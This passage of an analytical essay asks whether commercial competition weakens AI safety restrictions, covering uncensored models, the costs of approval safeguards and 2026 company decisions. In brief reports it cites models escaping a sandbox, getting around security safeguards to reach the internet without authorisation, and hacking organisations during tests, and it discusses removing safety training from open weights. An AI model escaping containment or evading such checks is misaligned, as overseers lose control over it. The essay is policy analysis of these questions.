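Whether a firm defects depends on what it would gain as well as on how easy defection is. Removing refusals from an open-weight model is also easy, but most businesses have little reason to do it. A firm that uses a model to sort invoices gains nothing if the model will also explain how to build a bomb. In the two-firm game, removing the refusals might bring in 1 point of extra business instead of 10, so even a combined cost of 2 would deter it.

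Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred the fine-tuned InstructGPT to base models of similar size. He thought they would probably still prefer it if the base models could use a lot of extra computing power. This shows that businesses value post-training as a whole, but not whether they value the refusals. Customers might well like a helpful model that never refuses better than either InstructGPT or a base model.

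The people who gain most from removing safety training are those whose requests it blocks. They include criminals, but also a programmer who wants help with a password script and researchers who study dangerous diseases. The thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face show real demand, though download counts don't measure how much of it is harmful.

By contrast, almost any firm that pays people to wait for an agent or supervise it can save money by giving the agent more autonomy, even if the firm means no harm and wants its systems to be safe. Commercial pressure may therefore mainly weaken the architectural limits on deployment, while the main risk from deliberate misuse is that someone will remove the safety training from the weights.

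This division has exceptions. Content restrictions can come under commercial pressure when they block enough legitimate work, as with image generators. Criminals benefit from autonomy too, since an agent can attempt many more break-ins than a person. And a developer in a hurry may do less safety training before release rather than remove it afterward.

The division still affects which remedies are likely to work. An ordinary firm has assets to lose and customers to keep, so higher liability or a cheaper safeguard can change its decision. Someone who wants an uncensored model for a crime is already risking prison and can act anonymously, so a higher fine for altering models would do little to deter them.

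### Restrictions that cost less

Firms don't have to apply an expensive safeguard to every action. If 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous and a safeguard makes those cost ten times as much, the average cost per action rises by only 9% (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09). In general, if a share f of actions costs m times as much, the overall increase is f(m − 1). A safeguard that makes an action cost 100 times as much adds only about 10% to the total if one action in 1,000 needs it.

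For example, a firm could let the assistant run tests unsupervised, but have three different models review a command that deletes customer records and then ask a person. Companies already treat employees this way when they let only a few people make payments from the company bank account.

The saving depends on recognising the dangerous actions. If the firm has to flag 5% of actions to be reasonably sure of catching the dangerous 1%, the tenfold safeguard adds 45%. If its system misses a tenth of the dangerous actions, those go ahead without the extra protection.

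A safety measure with a low average cost can still delay most long tasks. If a person must approve every dangerous action, and each action independently has a 1% chance of being dangerous, about 63% of tasks with 100 actions will stop at least once to wait for approval. The firm can reduce these delays by letting the agent work on a separate copy of the code and asking for a single approval before the changes reach the live product.

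Even 9% may be too much in some markets, since Leike thought a 10% tax could be prohibitive. But a restriction with a lower tax makes defection less attractive. If a lone defector would take only 53 of the market instead of 60, any c + r above 3 would stop it. Kokotajlo similarly argues that when AI systems that respect human values compete with systems that don't, small advantages from cutting ethical corners are a worry only if competition over cost and performance is extremely intense.

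Concentrating the burden on some tasks works well for approval requirements but not for a system with no action loop, because that restriction affects every task. A non-agentic system might sell better as an expensive safeguard that checks agents' actions, as Bengio and colleagues propose.

A firm can also replace a burdensome check with an easier one. Anthropic did this by making a classifier the default in place of human approval, and in its own study the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than human approval did. This weakens the claim that competition makes systems less safe. It still supports the claim that competition makes them more autonomous, because an effective automated check that is easy to run removes one of the best reasons to keep a person involved.

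### Rewards for reliable systems

Unreliable agents harm the firms that buy them. If the coding assistant deletes the firm's files, the firm bears the loss, so the fourth premise fails for that kind of harm. A vendor whose agent often did this would lose customers however fast the agent worked.

Vendors have a strong reason to prevent frequent mistakes but a weaker one to prevent rare disasters, which few buyers will see in a trial. Suppose an agent causes a serious accident once in 10,000 tasks. A buyer who tries it on 200 tasks has only about a 2% chance of seeing one, and may well choose it over a slower agent that is ten times safer. Insurance, independent tests and public accident reports could help, because they combine the experience of many buyers.

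Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that safety brings other rewards too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies use market-like forces to make others follow. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

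In the two-firm game, a firm would then gain something by keeping its restriction. If better recruitment is worth 3 a year, the firm keeps approval whenever c + r exceeds 7 instead of 10. The mechanism is believable, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's success. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to seem like a good fit for Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so other companies may get an exaggerated idea of how much those practices matter to recruits.

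Amodei himself calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Researchers choosing an employer may also have different priorities from firms choosing a coding assistant, so a company could attract researchers with careful testing and customers with fewer approval prompts.

### What developers gave up in 2026

AI companies' conduct in 2026 gives some evidence of how much they will give up for safety under competition. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the race model with public capabilities, in which a team can take precautions only to the extent that it is ahead. The change shows that Anthropic was unwilling to promise a pause regardless of what its rivals did, but it doesn't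 show that the company dropped any particular safeguard.

OpenAI paused work after safety problems had arisen. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes another delay in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. On 28 September, according to KTVU, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns.

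These decisions show that OpenAI would accept delay and lost sales when it saw a clear danger. They are weaker evidence of what it would give up without one. A company whose models have just broken into other organisations has much more to lose by carrying on, because it faces lawsuits, regulation and further attacks. Halting the Astra rollout probably cost the most, since OpenAI had already paid to develop the model. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, and some customers would have rejected it.

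Public calls for a slowdown are weaker evidence, because companies can make them without giving up much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, even if it required sacrifices.

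More than 1,100 people, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed a letter calling for the tools to pace development. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, the letter argued that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Firms stuck at 45 each in the two-firm game would be expected to argue this, since they would welcome a rule that moved them both back to 50. A leading company might also call for limits to hold back its rivals. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the proposals were a safety pause or a strategic retreat, and public statements alone aren't enough to tell.

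Even the commitment on evaluators has been hard to keep in full. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving evaluators some access, but argues that they haven't provided the promised employee-like access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is better evidence that it is willing to give up time for safety. Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his claim that this is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic didn't wait for its rivals to do the same, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of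 the argument that nobody can slow down alone.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work, with more than 100 others to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But smaller-scale experiments continued during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the lost time.

The company was also already moving quickly. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all work stopped for six weeks, the year's progress would still be about 1.8 times the previous year's.

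Critics have questioned whether the delay was a sacrifice. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. The blog accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had disclosed it to investors in October and lying to them would carry legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including updates to its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

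An earlier decision may have cost Anthropic more. The same blog quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back Mythos from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Holding back a finished model for four months delays revenue much more directly than waiting six weeks to start training one, but outsiders can't tell how much of that time Anthropic would have needed anyway.

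The rise in Anthropic's shares on the day Amodei announced the delay doesn't show that investors reward caution. WPXI reports that the shares rose 15.9%, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, as techtrenches.dev notes, and investors already knew about the delay from the October filing.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. This wait restricts how the company uses a finished model, so it is closer to an architectural restriction than a training delay is. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and that he wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic can end its own wait at any time, and because safety research is exempt, what the rule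 covers depends on how the company classifies its work.

In 2026 the companies mostly gave up time before training or releasing a model. They gave up much less autonomy in the products they were selling. On 7 August, eight days after disclosing that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would stop asking for approval by default. The two decisions are compatible, because the hacks were unrelated to Claude Code's approval prompts and Anthropic had evidence that its classifier worked better. A harder test would be whether a company keeps a restriction that works, that customers dislike and that no less burdensome check can replace, while its rivals drop theirs.
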